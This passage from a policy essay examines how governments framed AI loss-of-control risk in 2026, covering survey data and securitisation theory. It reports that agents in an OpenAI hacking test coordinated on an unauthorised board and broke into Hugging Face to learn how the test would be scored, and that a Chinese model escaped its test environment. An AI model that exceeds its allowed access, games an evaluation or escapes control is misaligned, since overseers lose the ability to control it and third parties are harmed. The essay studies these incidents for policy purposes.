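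Meanwhile, the Pentagon was moving faster on AI. It stated in its AI strategy of January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. In June a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and adopt the most advanced models more quickly.

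Between those two documents, the intelligence agencies had asked for careful engineering before military AI was widely deployed. Nothing in the order of events suggests that their warning slowed anything down, though an official could believe in both speed and careful engineering.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, the day before the House passed the defence bill, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The following month METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board it had not authorised, and some 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were trying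 mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test and less to steal the answers.

No enemy was involved, and nobody had told the agents to attack the company. Their motive was fairly ordinary, much like that of a schoolchild trying to find out what the examiner is looking for.

Several public documents had described something similar.

| Earlier warning | What it had in common with the break-in | What it lacked |
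|---|---|---|
| RAND's study for DHS, 2024 | AI pursues a score in a way its designers did not want | A response plan, which the researchers marked "not applicable" |
| China's safety framework, 2025 | AI acquires resources and escapes control | A probability |
| MI5's speech, October 2025 | Autonomous systems evade human oversight | An example or a date |
| US assessment, March 2026 | People must keep control of machines | Any account of how they might lose it |

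RAND's robot hand example is the closest match for the agents' motive. An official who had read all four documents would have been less surprised than most people in July, but still would not have known whom to call, what to disconnect, or whether the company had to report the incident.

A minister told Parliament that February that Britain's technology ministry had written loss-of-control scenarios, but the ministry had not published them. The government's decision in September to fund a new capability to respond to such incidents suggests that earlier preparations were incomplete. A 2025 forecast from the National Cyber Security Centre may also have misled officials. The centre judged that skilled people would need to stay involved in advanced cyber attacks until 2027, which gave officials a reason to look for human attackers.

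Much of the American response consisted of requests for information. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that members of a House cyber security subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, while a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed incidents of their own within two weeks. The three organisations' reports differed so much in detail and rigour that the researchers asked what a standard disclosure form should look like. Officials would not have had to ask for the basic facts if a reporting rule had been in place.

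California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state is right, OpenAI could have foreseen an event that governments had no plan for. That is quite possible, because OpenAI knew its models and how it had set up the test.

Policy and risk documents then changed in response to the same event. British ministers cited the summer's incidents when they announced new funding, and the Chinese standards committee added escapes of this kind to its September framework. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

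Nobody appears to have shown a link between the accord and any threat assessment. The break-in seems a more likely prompt, because the accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in and six months after the assessment. The accord's subject also fits the break-in better, since auditors and safety teams address what goes on inside the companies, whereas in March the agencies wrote about engineering AI for soldiers and intelligence analysts.

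### What security professionals expected

The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed American national security professionals about these dangers shortly before the break-in became public. It invited 350 people and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Among respondents, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and 93 per cent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. They answered more than 70 questions about timelines, warfare, policy and their own specialisms. Most responded online, and 16 were interviewed.

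The main results on loss of control were these.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said 10% or more |
| How likely is a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050? | One in four said 10% or more |
| Is the risk of catastrophe above the most you would accept? | 61% of those who answered both parts put the risk at or above their limit |
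| Could operators detect, stop and correct an agent that exceeded its limits? | 48% said it "depends entirely on implementation"; 26% thought it difficult or impossible |

On the scale that American intelligence agencies use, 33 per cent is "unlikely", and the range from 15 to 75 per cent runs from "very unlikely" to "likely". If the agencies' analysts disagree as much as these respondents did, that may explain why the 2026 assessment gave no probability. ODNI would have helped readers more by publishing the disagreement.

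Far more respondents gave a probability of at least 10% to AI operating outside human control than to a catastrophe. The two questions cover different periods, but many respondents evidently thought people could lose control of an AI system without disaster following. The Hugging Face break-in would be an example, depending on how broadly a respondent understood "outside human control".

The 61 per cent figure includes people who put the risk exactly at their threshold, so it does not show that a majority found the risk unacceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in one passage that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their threshold, which the figure does not support.

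The survey has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, which they acknowledge may favour people who already worry about AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey. The researchers describe the respondents as the people who write threat assessments, but only 21 per cent of those with government experience had served in an intelligence agency. Service in the Pentagon or the State Department was more common. The survey is therefore better evidence of the views of policy staff than of those of intelligence analysts.

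Respondents mostly ranked familiar threats highest. Seventy-two per cent put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, and 51 per cent included automated disinformation. The agencies had dropped AI-made disinformation from their assessment only months before. Weaknesses in AI systems and people gradually handing over decisions to AI were each in the top three for 39 per cent.

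In their written answers, respondents said that the government had no threshold or procedure for acting on a sign of lost control. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. If they are right, a better-worded warning would not have helped much, because the officials receiving it had no agreed way to respond.

### Threat language and risk language

The official description of Harrigan's amendment presented a concern about the behaviour of machines as a concern about China, a shift that scholars of securitisation would recognise. In their theory, an issue becomes a security matter when an audience accepts that the survival of something people value, usually the nation, is at stake and that there is no time for normal procedure, whether or not the danger is real.

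Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied this to 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, CNN and The New York Times. They distinguish threat language from risk language. Threat language names an adversary and stresses urgency, which justifies secrecy and freedom from the usual constraints. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm, which justifies precautions such as regulation and safety margins.

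In response to the Hugging Face break-in, an official thinking in terms of threats would ask which enemy could use such agents and might classify the details. An official thinking in terms of risks would instead ask how the test environment failed, and might require every developer to report similar failures.

The researchers labelled passages by subject and counted which subjects occurred together. "Regulation" appeared 66 times with "risk" and 7 times with "threat". "Risk" is three times as common in the texts, but even allowing for that, "regulation" was about three times as likely to accompany it. "Militarization" appeared with "risk" and "threat" at nearly the same rate, and was more than twice as likely to accompany "adversary" as either of them. "Adversary" appeared with "regulation" only once.

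The counts do not prove that language shapes policy, because a defence ministry would write about enemies and weapons whatever theory it held, and the researchers found that the choice of language depends largely on the institution. They still conclude that managing AI as a risk, within ordinary policymaking, allows more durable and cooperative responses.

Harrigan's amendment illustrates what worries them. Besides the classified assessments and database, he wanted the Pentagon to consider borrowing the rules that protect nuclear secrets, and to study whether it should run a single, highly secure project to build artificial general intelligence. Secrecy has some justification, since a thief who copied an advanced model would have most of what its developer spent years making. But a secret project would also hide control problems from the outside scientists most likely to notice them, and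 would leave little to discuss with Beijing.

The reply to this argument is that governments act on threats but only study risks. American experience partly supports this. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, written in risk language, led to RAND's study but no published plan. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify as mainly risk language, lasted less than fifteen months before his successor revoked it. The chip controls, which are explicitly aimed at a rival, have survived a change of president, although with exceptions.

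British experience suggests the opposite. The AI Security Institute began as a response to AI's risks in general and survived the change of government in 2024, though in 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", presumably because they thought the new word would help it. The funding ministers announced in September 2026 followed incidents in testing and development that no hostile state had caused. Ministers needed an urgent reason to act, but it did not have to involve an enemy.

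Threat language probably does bring attention and money sooner. But officials then direct them at the enemy, as the House proposed to do with yearly assessments of Chinese AI, even though the next escape may start in an American laboratory. A government can also keep a model's inner workings secret and still publish how its agents got out of a test. Since a Chinese model escaped its test environment that summer too, engineers in both countries would have found each other's reports useful.
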